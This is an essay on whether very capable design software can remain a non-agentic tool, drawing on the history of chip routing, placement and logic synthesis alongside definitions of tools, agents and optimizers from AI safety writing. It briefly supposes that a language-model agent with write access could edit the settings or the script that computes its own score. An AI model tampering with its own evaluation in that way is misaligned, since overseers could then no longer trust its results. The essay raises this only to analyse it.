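# Can superhuman design tools stay non-agentic? The evidence from electronic design automation

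## Tools, agents and the steps of designing a chip

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design, optimize and check electronic circuits, mainly chips. It starts from a description of what a circuit should do and works out, in stages, which components the circuit needs, where each one goes on the silicon and how the wires run between them. Programs began to take over this work about sixty years ago. A large chip now has tens of billions of transistors, and no team of engineers could place and wire them by hand. The software is far better than people at several of these tasks.

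That makes the field a source of evidence on whether very capable AI can remain a tool, which matters for AI safety. Some researchers worry that such an AI would pursue goals of its own, and one proposed remedy is to build AI that computes answers and leaves the acting to people. EDA seems to be a long-standing precedent, since its strong optimizers are in daily commercial use and stop after returning a layout. The evidence is less clear than this suggests, because the programs differ greatly, the newest run on language models and issue their own commands, and people use "tool" and "agent" in several senses, sometimes without noticing the change.

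### Karnofsky's definition

The usual form of the distinction between tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood the institute's view, a future general AI would have a utility function, a single measure of how good an outcome is, and would reshape the world to maximize it. Karnofsky replied that existing software does not work like that.

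The example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Getting the driver to follow the route is not one of the program's goals, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. The agent instead executes A. Programmers can choose either second step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson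 answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidate answers with their scores instead.

This definition sets no limit on how strong an optimizer a tool AI can be, because the optimizing happens in the step that tools and agents share. The definition also holds the data D fixed. A tool that would do better with more data reports this but does not collect the data itself, except perhaps by a few simple methods that people have approved beforehand.

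A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They considered a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could add a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and carries out whichever action scores best. Karnofsky granted that a predictor that good would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting."

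Chip engineers routinely connect such programs with scripts, and may never look at one program's output before it is passed to the next. Each program still meets Karnofsky's definition of a tool, since it computes a result and reports it, but the report often goes to another program instead of a person. Whether the whole chain is a tool depends on what one counts as part of it.

### Three things people call an agent

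"Agent" is harder to define than "tool." In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and trace the disagreement to the term's beginnings in computer science in the 1970s. Three of the term's uses come up in chip design.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, has a formal definition of an agent. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. Its task is to maximize the expected total reward. Actions can be anything from motor voltages to purely computational steps. Sutton and Barto chose "agent" over the engineers' term "controller" only because it means something to a wider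 audience. A program that learns to lay out a chip one block at a time fits this definition. The state is the partly filled chip, the action is a position for the next block, and the reward is a score for the finished layout. Such a program can be an agent in this sense without affecting anything outside its own memory.

Software companies use "agent" for a kind of product. OpenAI's definition, which Lassiter and Bent quote, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows, where programmers fix the sequence of steps in code in advance. In an agent, the language model directs the process by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a stricter definition to decide which products to catalog in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required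 autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment and generality. In practice this meant at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, a free choice among tools, and write access to a computer. A language-model agent that only designs chips could meet most of these criteria and still fail on generality. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" as shorthand, without implying human-like intention.

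The safety worry is instead about a system that steers the world toward an outcome and finds another way when something blocks it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe will stop the water well, but it will not adjust to a wider pipe. A thermostat fails the test too. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a thermostat wired to an air conditioner in place of the heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still.

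Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained reinforcement-learning program is usually not an agent by their test, because once training ends and its policy is frozen, it will generally behave as before even if its actions now have different effects. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy under different conditions. A learned chip-layout program can therefore be an agent in Sutton and Barto's sense but not in Kenton's.

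Levine thinks the common assumption that software cannot have goals holds for calculators and compilers but is increasingly misleading for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. EDA includes both kinds of software. Some of its programs are almost literally compilers, and there are now language models that run those programs.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behavior or by probing a model's internal states. If so, no experiment will establish whether a chip design program has a goal. Experiments can still test whether assuming a goal helps predict what the program does when conditions change. Suppose someone alters the wiring program so that crowded layouts become easier to wire than sparse ones. A conventional layout program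 will produce the same positions as before. A language-model agent that reads the wiring report may well try a denser layout next. A fixed script could do the same, but only if its programmer had foreseen the situation and written a branch for it.

### Selection and control

"Optimizer" is also ambiguous. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two senses, selection and control. Selection means trying candidates, getting a score for each and keeping the best. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a search method that randomly changes a candidate solution and, early on, accepts some changes that make it worse so that it doesn't get stuck. The search can construct any candidate, a poor one wastes only computing time, and only the final output matters.

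Control means acting in a world where the effects of each action can't be undone. A heat-seeking missile gets one flight, so it cannot try a left turn, score the result and take the turn back. Each turn also affects which turns it can make later. Judging how well it steered is harder than judging a search, because it means comparing the flight with ones that never took place.

The distinction between tools and agents does not match the distinction between selection and control. A thermostat is a controller that acts directly on the world, but it never calculates a best action, and nobody fears it. Karnofsky's agent does calculate one, using the same search as the tool. A chess program combines selection and control. It is a controller while it plays a game, since every move counts, but it chooses each move by examining many candidates, which is selection. If it displays its top-ranked move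 instead of playing it, it becomes a tool, but its search is the same.

Cases that mix selection and control are common in chip design. A layout program based on annealing is plain selection, and it discards enormous numbers of layouts. A program that tunes the settings of other design tools also selects, but one trial can take hours, so the choice of what to try next matters a good deal. Demski noticed that every evaluation in a search uses resources, and that allocating them well is a small control problem inside the selection. The founders of reinforcement learning had control in mind, but people now often use it offline as a form of selection, to produce one good final result.

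Demski did not consider the distinction between selection and control settled. The best available definition, that selection is offline and control is online, fits natural selection poorly, because natural selection never stops to deliver a final answer. The essay ends by suggesting that the two terms may describe ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system. A rough distinction is enough for chip design. How hard a program searches is separate from how freely it acts, so we can infer little about its freedom to act from evidence that it searches very well.

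### A small circuit, from specification to tape-out

Suppose a machine needs a warning light that comes on after ten pulses from a sensor and stays on until someone presses reset. The full specification is this behavior plus the requirement that the circuit work with a clock that ticks every 10 nanoseconds.

An engineer describes the behavior in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. The code sets the count to zero on reset, adds one on each pulse if the count is below ten, and keeps the light on while the count equals ten. The engineer then simulates the code, feeding in pulses and watching the light, to catch mistakes while they are easy to fix.

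Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. The components are logic gates and flip-flops, which store one bit each, and they come from a library of ready-drawn cells for the factory's process. Ten in binary is 1010, so the counter needs four flip-flops, plus perhaps sixteen gates. Many different netlists would work. For example, the circuit could detect ten by checking all four bits, or it could use one gate to check only the eights bit and the twos bit, because the count never goes past ten and no smaller number has both bits set. An engineer can quickly see that two bits are enough, but a synthesis program finds this only if it can work out which counts never occur.

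The next stages turn the netlist into a layout. The *Newcomers' Tutorial* for LibreLane, an open-source design system, lists them as floorplanning, placement, clock-tree synthesis and routing. Floorplanning sets the outline of the chip, the power grid and the positions of any macros, which are large prebuilt blocks such as memories. The counter has no macros.

Placement gives every cell a position. If the counter's twenty cells were all the same size, they would fit into twenty slots in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and a commercial design can have millions of cells. So a placement program has to search, and it needs an objective function, a number to raise or lower. People want a chip with low power, high performance and small area (PPA). Measuring PPA properly for every candidate would take far too long, so the program uses a proxy that is quicker to compute, traditionally the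 estimated total length of wire. In the flow that OpenLane documents, one program first spreads the cells out roughly and another shifts them into legal positions.

Clock-tree synthesis adds the wiring and amplifiers that bring each clock tick to the four flip-flops at nearly the same time. Routing draws the remaining wires through several layers of metal, again in a rough pass and then an exact one. Once the real wires are drawn, software can estimate the delays and check that every signal arrives within its 10 nanoseconds.

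The engineer finds out whether the placement was any good during routing. Kahng (2021) notes in *Advancing Placement* that nobody knows a placement is routable until a router has succeeded with it, and that the answer depends on which router is used. Moving a cell also changes which gate sizes are best, and new gate sizes change where the cells should go, so commercial programs interleave the stages and repeat them several times instead of running each once in order.

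Kahng also writes that placement programs become "noisy and chaotic" at the limit of their abilities. A tiny change in the input can rearrange much of the layout, and better solutions are harder to predict. A search among a vast number of nearly equal solutions will behave this way even with no goal beyond its score, so surprising output is poor evidence of goal-directed behavior.

The last design step is signoff, a set of independent checks that a layout must pass before manufacture. Some confirm that the shapes on each layer are wide enough and far enough apart for the factory to produce. Others compare the layout with the netlist or repeat the timing analysis with more care. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. (OpenLane lists writing the layout file under "Tapeout" and runs signoff afterwards, but a layout should pass signoff before it goes to the factory.) Engineers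 call the whole sequence of programs and settings a flow.

### Five questions

Karnofsky's definition classifies programs by their last instruction. It leaves five questions open, and these apply to a 1960s routing program as well as to a language model.

1. **What does it search over?** The placement program's candidates are lists of coordinates. No list of coordinates, however odd, amounts to a change in the signoff checks. A language-model agent that writes commands has a much wider space, and some of the commands in it do change the checks.

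2. **Who sets the objective?** For the counter, a person does most of it. The smallest settings file that VLSIDA, a chip design research group, gives for LibreLane names the design, the RTL file, the clock signal, the clock period and the factory process, and everything else has a default. People often override a few of the defaults, such as how densely to pack the cells. The formula for wire length came from whoever wrote the placement program. It gets harder to say who set the objective when a program picks its own intermediate targets.

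3. **What can it change outside its own working memory while it runs?** In LibreLane, very little. FOSSi Foundation's *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (2025) describes each step as essentially a function that takes in one state of the design and puts out a new one, leaving the original as it was. An agent with write access to the same computer might be able to edit the RTL, the settings or the script that computes its score. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent by definition, because it has to be beyond the agent's power to change at will. On a real computer that is a matter of file permissions.

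4. **What does it carry from one run to the next?** The stated aim of LibreLane is that the same tools, flow and configuration give the same result, and a flow that achieves this carries nothing over. A learned placement program keeps the weights of its neural network, a settings tuner may keep a record of past trials, and a language-model agent may keep notes. The point of Kenton and colleagues about training applies here. A program that cannot adapt within a run may still adapt across many of them, if something goes on updating it in between.

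5. **What can reject its output?** A router can fail on a bad placement, signoff can fail a bad layout, and an engineer can throw out either. It matters whether the check is independent of the optimizer, and also what the check covers. Signoff would catch two of the counter's wires running too close together. It would not catch a specification that said ten pulses when the machine needed nine.

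## Routing and placement by fixed algorithms

Until the 1960s, people drew the wiring of electronic circuits by hand. A drafter had to connect each pair of terminals on a circuit board without touching the wires already drawn. This work, called routing, was among the first design tasks that programs took over. Routing comes after placement in the design flow, but its basic algorithm is simpler, so it is a better place to start.

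### Lee's maze algorithm

C. Y. Lee published the algorithm in 1961. O'Reilly's *Maze routing*, a textbook excerpt, describes a program that treats the surface as a grid of squares and works in two phases. It first numbers the squares by their distance from the start, spreading outward until it reaches the target. It then traces a path back to the start through decreasing numbers.

In the grid below, the program has to connect S to T. It cannot enter the squares marked #, or the two marked X, which are the terminals of another wire.

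| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | # | 6 | |
| **3** | S | 1 | # | 5 | T |
| **4** | X | 2 | 3 | 4 | X |

Squares a2 and b3 are one step from S, so they get a 1. Their free neighbors get a 2, and the numbering continues outward until it reaches T on the sixth step. The program then traces back from T through d3, d4, c4, b4 and b3, numbered 5 down to 1, and draws the wire along them.

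According to lecture notes from KFUPM, a Saudi university, the algorithm always finds a shortest path if any path exists. This follows from the numbering, since the wave reaches squares in order of distance. A human drafter therefore cannot find a shorter path for a single wire on a grid.

This method wastes a lot of work because the wave spreads in every direction. If the target is 100 squares away on an open grid, the program numbers about 20,000 squares before reaching it. Memory was also a problem. Electronic Design's *What's The Difference* describes a 1970s routing system that ran on a computer with 64 kilobytes. The router in Soukup's *Fast Maze Router* saved time by heading straight for the target and using Lee's wave only to get around obstacles. It was 10 to 50 times faster on typical two-layer boards, and it still guaranteed a connection.

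### Wires that block each other

The first wire can block the second. On the grid above, the wire from S to T runs through b4 and closes off the X at a4, whose only other neighbor is S, so the second connection fails even though there is room for both. If the program had started with X, that wire would have run straight along the bottom row in four steps, and S could still have reached T over the top in eight.

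Lee's algorithm routes one wire at a time, so it cannot account for this in advance. Early routers left such connections unfinished, and a person completed them by hand, sometimes by moving wires the program had already drawn.

Rip-up-and-reroute shifts wires automatically. When a connection fails, the program removes some of the wires in the way, routes the failed connection, and finds new paths for the removed wires. On this grid it would remove the wire from S to T, after which both connections fit. On a crowded surface the rerouted wires may block others in turn, so the programmer must also decide how the program chooses which wires to remove and when it gives up. Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design*, call it the most common technique for detailed routing, but say that it often produces needless detours on congested designs.

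Many later routers therefore keep a record of congestion. They first route on a coarse grid, where each boundary between neighboring regions has a capacity. If 13 wires cross a boundary with room for 10, the overflow is 3. The program then raises the penalty for crossing that boundary and reroutes, and wires with a low-penalty alternative go elsewhere. The penalty rises each round that the boundary stays crowded.

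Chip routing is now normally fully automatic. According to Wikipedia's *Routing (electronic design automation)*, a chip can have far too many nets to route by hand, and when the router fails, engineers usually change the placement to make room instead of drawing the missing wires themselves. By contrast, Electronic Design reports that the vast majority of circuit board designers still don't use automatic routers, after decades of work on them.

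### Splitting the circuit in two

Early placement programs split the netlist into two groups, gave each group half of the chip, and repeated this inside each half until the pieces were small enough to arrange directly. A good split cuts few nets, because every cut net needs a wire from one half to the other.

In 1970 Brian Kernighan and Shen Lin published a procedure for improving a split of cells into two equal halves. It finds the pair of cells, one from each half, whose exchange would most reduce the number of connections between the halves. It exchanges them, even if that raises the count, and locks both in place. It repeats this until every cell has changed sides, which reproduces the original split with the halves reversed. It then keeps only the exchanges up to the point where the count was lowest.

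Suppose each half has four cells, and the four exchanges change the count by +1, −3, +1 and +1. The running totals are +1, −2, −1 and 0, so the program keeps the first two exchanges and undoes the rest. A program that accepted only improvements would have stopped before the first exchange. The program then repeats the whole pass until a pass fails to lower the count.

Placement by partitioning is fast and can handle large netlists. Yan and colleagues note that solving each part independently lowers the quality of the placement.

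### Simulated annealing

Most placement programs measure wire by half-perimeter wirelength. For each net, the program takes the smallest rectangle that contains all of the net's pins and adds the width to the height:

(largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

The goal is to minimize the total half-perimeter of the nets' bounding boxes. For a net with two or three pins, the half-perimeter equals the length of the shortest wire that could connect them using only horizontal and vertical segments. For larger nets, it can underestimate the wire needed. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 10 have a half-perimeter of 20, but connecting them takes 30 units of wire.

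In a small example, three cells, A, B and C, must be placed in three slots at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (10, 20). One net joins all three cells. Each cell also has its own net to a fixed terminal at the edge of the chip. A's terminal is at (12, 0), B's at (20, 16) and C's at (0, 15).

| Arrangement | A's net | B's net | C's net | Shared net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: A at (0, 0), B at (20, 0), C at (10, 20) | 12 | 16 | 15 | 40 | 83 |
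| After swapping A and C | 22 | 16 | 15 | 40 | 93 |
| After then swapping A and B | 8 | 14 | 15 | 40 | 77 |

The starting arrangement totals 83 units. Swapping A and C raises the total to 93, and the other two possible swaps raise it to 99 and 101. A program that accepts only improvements therefore stays at 83, although the best of the six arrangements totals 77.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, found a way out of such traps in physics. To grow a good crystal, one melts the material and cools it slowly, because rapid cooling freezes in defects. They argued that accepting only improvements is like rapid cooling. Their program makes random changes and always accepts one that lowers the objective function or leaves it the same. It accepts a change that raises the objective function by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a number they called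 the temperature.

The program accepts the swap that adds 10 units with a probability of exp(−10/20), or about 0.61, at a temperature of 20, and exp(−10/2), or about 0.007, at a temperature of 2. Once it has accepted that swap, the swap that leads to 77 is an improvement, so the program accepts it whenever it comes up.

The program starts at a high temperature and cools in slow stages, because at a constant high temperature it would not stay in the best arrangement. Any swap away from that arrangement makes the result at least 16 units worse. At a temperature of 20, the program accepts a swap that is 16 units worse about 45% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it does so about once in 3,000 tries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that the rough features of the solution settle first, at high temperatures, and the details later.

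Simulated annealing needs only a list of permitted changes and a way to score the result, so people soon applied it to other problems. *Global Wiring by Simulated Annealing* (1983) reports better routing than conventional methods and uses the annealed results as the standard for judging those methods. The TimberWolf package made annealing popular for placement in the mid-1980s. O'Reilly's *The placement algorithm in TimberWolf* explains that in the first stage the program could move a cell, swap two cells or mirror one, and that cells could overlap. The second stage removed the overlaps and swapped only neighbors.

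### Placement by solving equations

Annealing changes one or two cells at a time, which is slow when there are millions. Analytical placement moves all the cells together by treating their coordinates as unknowns in a formula. The simplest version replaces the length of each connection with its square, as if every wire were a spring, and finds the positions that minimize the total.

Groeneveld (2021), in *From Hard-Coded Heuristics to ML-Driven Optimization*, gives a three-cell example. Each cell connects to the other two. The first also connects to a terminal at (0, 0), and the third to one at (100, 50). Minimizing the squared lengths gives three linear equations for the x coordinates and three for the y coordinates:

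- 3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 0
- −x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 0
- −x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = 100

The y equations are the same with 50 in place of 100. The solution puts the cells at (37.5, 18.75), (50, 25) and (62.5, 31.25), evenly spaced on the straight line between the terminals. The program solves the equations once and never compares candidate placements.

In a real circuit, the springs pull thousands of cells on top of one another in the middle of the chip, so the program also has to spread them out. Placers such as ePlace and RePlAce treat each cell as a positively charged particle that repels the others. They add the energy of the charges to the wirelength and move all the cells in small steps that lower the sum. A later step shifts the cells into legal rows.

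Analytical placers appeared in the early 1980s, were partly displaced by annealing, and came back into use as circuits grew. The newest ones run on graphics processors (GPUs). DREAMPlace reimplements RePlAce's method in PyTorch, a toolkit for training neural networks, because placement and training both adjust a huge list of numbers to reduce a calculated score. Yan and colleagues report that it runs over 30 times as fast as placers on ordinary processors. DREAMPlace still contains no trained network. The numbers it adjusts are the cells' positions, and it starts afresh with each circuit.

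### How close the programs come to the best placement

These programs work far faster and at a far larger scale than humans can, but that doesn't show how good their placements are. Nobody knows the best placement for a real chip, so the program's answer can't be compared with it.

*Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (Chang, Cong and Xie, 2003) tests placers on circuits whose shortest possible total net length is known. Its generator, PEKO, first arranges equal-sized modules in a near-square block, then adds nets one at a time, each connecting modules in the tightest possible cluster. A small example has nine modules and ten nets. Six nets have two pins and a length of 1, while two have three pins and two have four, all with a length of 2, for a total of 14. Each net is as short as a net with that many pins can be, so no arrangement can have a total below 14.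 The placer receives the connections without the positions and has to find a good arrangement.

Chang and colleagues generated 18 such circuits with 12,506 to 210,341 modules, matching the numbers of modules and the mix of net sizes in a set of IBM designs. They ran three academic placers and QPlace, a commercial placer from Cadence. The average wirelength was 1.46 times the optimum for the best placer, the academic mPL, 1.84 times for QPlace, and 2.38 times for the worst. On circuits ten times larger, the ratios rose by 0.04 to 0.25, and several placers ran out of memory or time.

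These results attracted attention because the best tools of the day were using about 50% more wire than necessary, or more. But PEKO circuits are unusual, because all the modules are the same size and every net in the best solution is local, whereas real chips also have wires that cross long distances. Chang and colleagues pointed out both limits and added that the circuits do not measure routability or delay.

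A follow-up, *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2007), tested how much this matters. It reports that newer placers had cut the excess on PEKO to about 12–40%. To build circuits with long nets, Cong and colleagues took a placement of a realistic circuit, kept every cell in place, and changed some of the connections so that the long nets formed chains between fixed points. Each chain runs between its ends without doubling back, so its total length equals the distance between them, and no other placement can shorten it. About 60–70% of the original nets were unchanged. The placers' worst result on any of these circuits was 1.07 times the optimum. Cong and colleagues think these circuits are easier because a cell on a chain has a range of equally good positions.

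A third set of circuits combined small cells, large macros and empty space. For most of these, the known placement was within 3% of the optimum. On average, each of nine academic placers used between 1.20 and 3.51 times the wirelength of the known placement. For one small circuit, Cong and colleagues drew a line from where each module had ended up to where it should have been, and found that whole regions had shifted together. Often, the remaining excess wirelength could be removed only by moving large groups of modules slightly at the same time, so a program that improves one small window at a time would not fix it.

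The size of the gap thus depends heavily on the kind of circuit, and none of these circuits computes anything useful. Kahng wrote in 2021 that the gap on real designs was still unknown, and that the field arguably knew no more about it than it had twenty years earlier.

### Programs against human designers

Programs can be compared with human designers even when the best possible layout is unknown. *Quantifying Academic Placer Performance on Custom Designs* (Ward, Papa, Li and colleagues, 2011) makes this comparison on two circuits based on real processor parts. One rotates a string of 512 bits by a chosen amount, and the other is a large tree of AND and OR gates. Each has over 130,000 movable cells and a layout made by human designers.

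All the academic placers did worse than the human designers. On the first circuit, the best placer used 1.45 times as much wire as the human layout and still left some cells overlapping. On the second, the best used 1.25 times as much. One placer found no legal solution for either circuit. Ward and colleagues suspected that the tight packing caused the gap, so they added empty space and had the human layouts redone to match. The gap narrowed to a little over 10% in the best cases, partly because the human layouts now used more wire.

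Both circuits consist of one small pattern repeated hundreds of times, so the people could arrange the pattern carefully and copy it instead of placing 130,000 cells individually. Signals then line up from one copy to the next. The automatic placers received only a flat list of connections and didn't recover the pattern. Alpert, Swartzlander and Pan likewise found that the gap between manual and automatic placement widens as a design contains more of this regular logic, and they proposed a flow that places regular and irregular logic at the same time.

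People also kept an advantage with macros. Groeneveld calls the placement of millions of similar small cells a solved problem, but says that tools give inconsistent results for 5 to 100 macros of very different shapes, and an expert placing them by hand often does better. Analytical placers work by following a smooth slope, which small cells provide because moving one changes the overall result only a little. Moving a macro may disturb everything around it. Kahng wrote that only human experts can find workable placements when hundreds of macros fill 90% or more of a block, though Google had recently reported that a learned method matched or beat them.

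These programs are strong optimizers, but each is superhuman only at some tasks. Lee's algorithm is unbeatable at connecting two points, but a router built on it can still do worse than a drafter on a whole board. Modern placers have no human competitors at placing irregular logic on a large scale, but people have beaten placers on circuits with visible structure.

### What the programs control

A router searches over paths on a grid. Kernighan and Lin's procedure searches over ways to split a circuit, and a placer searches over positions for the circuit's cells.

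People wrote the objectives, choosing wirelength as the proxy and setting the weights that combine it with other aims. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues used annealing to divide a circuit between two chips, they added a penalty for an uneven split, with a coefficient that sets how much unevenness to accept for one fewer signal between the chips. Modern placers shift the weights of wirelength, timing, density and congestion during a run, which Kahng describes as still very much an art. A router that raises the penalty for crowded regions also changes its own scoring as it runs. Both kinds of tool make these changes by a fixed rule.

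While running, the programs change only their own working memory and the files where they write results. They carry nothing over from one circuit to the next. Each annealing run starts again at a high temperature, with no record of which swaps worked in earlier runs. The programs improved from version to version because developers compared them on shared test circuits and rewrote the code. Kahng counts 14 academic placement contests since 2005 and credits them with much of the progress.

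An engineer or a later step in the flow can reject the placer's output. The placer has no mechanism for contesting the rejection, and it will produce another placement if someone changes the settings and reruns it.

### Whether accepting a worse move is planning

In the three-cell example, annealing adds 10 units of wire and then removes 16. The program calculates the chance of accepting a swap from the added wire and the temperature alone, without evaluating the next swap, whereas a chess player who sacrifices a piece has thought about the later moves. At the same temperature, a swap that adds 10 units and leads to no later saving has the same 0.61 chance of acceptance.

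Any foresight comes from the cooling schedule, which people designed knowing that many searches need to get worse before they get better. The program doesn't really sacrifice anything when it accepts a worse placement. In Demski's terms this is selection, so a bad placement uses only a moment of computing time, and the program can keep a copy of the best one it has found.

Kernighan and Lin's procedure comes somewhat closer to planning, because it tries a series of exchanges before selecting how many to keep. But it chooses each exchange for its immediate effect and checks only afterwards whether the series was worthwhile.

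Lee's algorithm has a better claim than either. It works out a complete route before drawing any of it, and roboticists call the same kind of search path planning. It also finds another route when something blocks the direct one, which is a common sign of goal-directed behavior. If we assume the router is trying to reach T, we can predict quite well what it will do when someone adds an obstacle.

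The assumption fails when making the connection would require changing the grid. If walls surround T completely, the program numbers every square it can reach and reports failure. A person who badly wanted the connection might delete a wall, move T or ask for another layer of metal. A rip-up router can remove wires, but only because a programmer gave it that option. The steps in the program's plan are squares for a wire to occupy, not actions it takes in the world. This is planning of a sort, but it does not give the program the goal of having anyone use the route.

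### Why stronger search did not widen their reach

Placement programs became much more powerful between Kernighan and Lin's procedure and DREAMPlace, but their output remained a set of positions. The three-cell example shows why. The shared net accounts for 40 of the 83 units of wire, so deleting it would save far more than the best sequence of swaps. Annealing can't find this saving because the program can only swap cells, and even a computer a thousand times faster would only try the same six arrangements more often.

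Programmers added the programs' new abilities. TimberWolf could mirror a cell because its developers included that move. Today's commercial tools also change the netlist during placement by resizing gates and inserting amplifiers, using operations that engineers designed to preserve the circuit's logic. The set of permitted changes grew over the same decades as the search improved, but the better search did not cause that growth.

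More search can still cause harm within these limits, because the objective is only a proxy. Kirkpatrick and colleagues warned in 1983 that the placement with the shortest estimated wires may be impossible to route, because too many wires may need the same space. *Progress of Placement Optimization for Accelerating VLSI Physical Design* (2023) similarly criticizes classical placers, most of which academic researchers tested on wirelength alone. A stronger optimizer will pack cells more tightly wherever that improves the objective, including where the router then fails. Developers responded by adding congestion estimates to the objective, or by temporarily enlarging cells in crowded areas so that the placer leaves more room.

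All this depends on how people wrote the programs, so it supports the limited claim that if the search space contains only positions, better search finds only better positions. We can't infer from it what an equally strong optimizer would do if its search space included deleting nets or editing the score.

Speed has also changed how engineers use placers. Kahng notes that GPU placers are fast enough to run inside a loop that adjusts the floorplan and uses a full placement as a quick forecast for the next adjustment. The placer works as before, but another program now acts on its output. The engineer who built the loop decided what that program may change.

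## Logic synthesis and the checks that made it trusted

Logic synthesis chooses a circuit's gates, so a mistake there can produce a chip that computes the wrong thing. Placement, a later step, can waste wire but doesn't change the circuit's logic. Engineers chose gates by hand until the 1980s, and many doubted that a program could do it well or correctly.

### IBM's first synthesized chips

In the late 1970s, IBM's mainframe designers drew flowcharts of each chip's behavior, which they could simulate, and then worked out by hand which gates would produce that behavior. A program called SAS proved mathematically that the gates matched the flowcharts. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010), Darringer, who led IBM's synthesis project, recalls designers complaining that they had to design the machine twice. Because SAS could already check the gates, he wondered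 whether a program could also generate them.

Many managers "knew this couldn't be done" because earlier attempts had failed. Those programs flattened the logic into two levels of gates, which textbook methods could simplify. But real chips had paths 20 or 30 gates deep, and flattening them made the number of terms explode. Darringer's group gave up on finding the best circuit. Their Logic Synthesis System (LSS) translated the flowchart literally into gates, then made many small replacements that each preserved the circuit's function. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) explains that the result only had to meet the same speed, area and testability requirements as manual designs, which weren't optimal either. *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations* (Joyner, Berman and colleagues, 1981) adds that design changes had become so expensive that correctness now mattered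 more and saving a few circuits mattered less.

One of the first three chips used one fewer circuit than the manual version. The manual version's designer checked all 20 or so pages of logic diagrams, complained that they were unreadable, and eventually accepted the result. Darringer admits that the researchers had spent much longer on the chip than the designer had.

IBM adopted LSS more widely because of a staff shortage. The manager of a project of about 100 chips, which had started late, could not find enough designers and decided to risk using LSS. Darringer remembers it producing 96 of the 100 chips automatically, while *LSS* (Darringer, 1984) gives the figure as 90% of more than a hundred. By the late 1980s every IBM chip went through LSS, though designers still repaired some of the results by hand.

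### Why designers resisted, and what changed their minds

A group at General Electric under Aart de Geus built a similar program and left in the mid-1980s to found Synopsys, whose Design Compiler became the standard synthesis tool. In Electronic Design's *Technology X*, de Geus describes an early test on a circuit of about 70 gates, in which the program's version was 30% smaller and 30% faster than the manual one. Designers who saw such results "flat-out didn't believe it" and could not tell whether the new netlist was the same design. The group had to write another program that turned netlists back into schematics so that designers could check.

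Sun Microsystems reacted in much the same way, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Aart de Geus* (2009). Synopsys took a circuit Sun had already designed and returned a version within minutes that was again 30% smaller and faster. Sun's engineers said the result had to be wrong, checked it for two or three weeks, and found that it worked.

Some designers feared for their jobs. Others objected that a chip project could decide a company's future and a new design method put the project's schedule at risk, as Harvey Jones, Synopsys's first chief executive, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Harvey Jones* (2009). Synopsys therefore began by letting designers finish a circuit as usual, run it through the optimizer in parallel, and keep whichever version was better. Once designers trusted the optimizer, it was easy for them to move to writing RTL and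 letting the program produce all the gates.

Designers also had to give up some freedom, such as choosing the size of individual transistors inside a gate. At Intel, where engineers had always tuned transistors by hand, every project group wanted its own cells, and agreeing on a common library became one of the company's most political assignments. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (2016) that the head of the 486 processor project asked whether code written by Berkeley students was reliable enough for production. The code was reliable enough, and Intel used it for the chip's control logic.

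Most of these accounts come from people who built or sold the tools, who naturally remember the successes. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *HDLs and logic synthesis tool released* reports that early synthesized netlists tended to be larger and slower than manual ones, and that the tools became common only after timing analysis and equivalence checking matured around 1990. *Experiments in Logic Optimization* (1988), from Bell Labs, is the most systematic comparison. It tested two university programs on 93 designs and found their results competitive with manual design. Stronger optimization methods improved the results by 10–30% but took at least twice as much computation.

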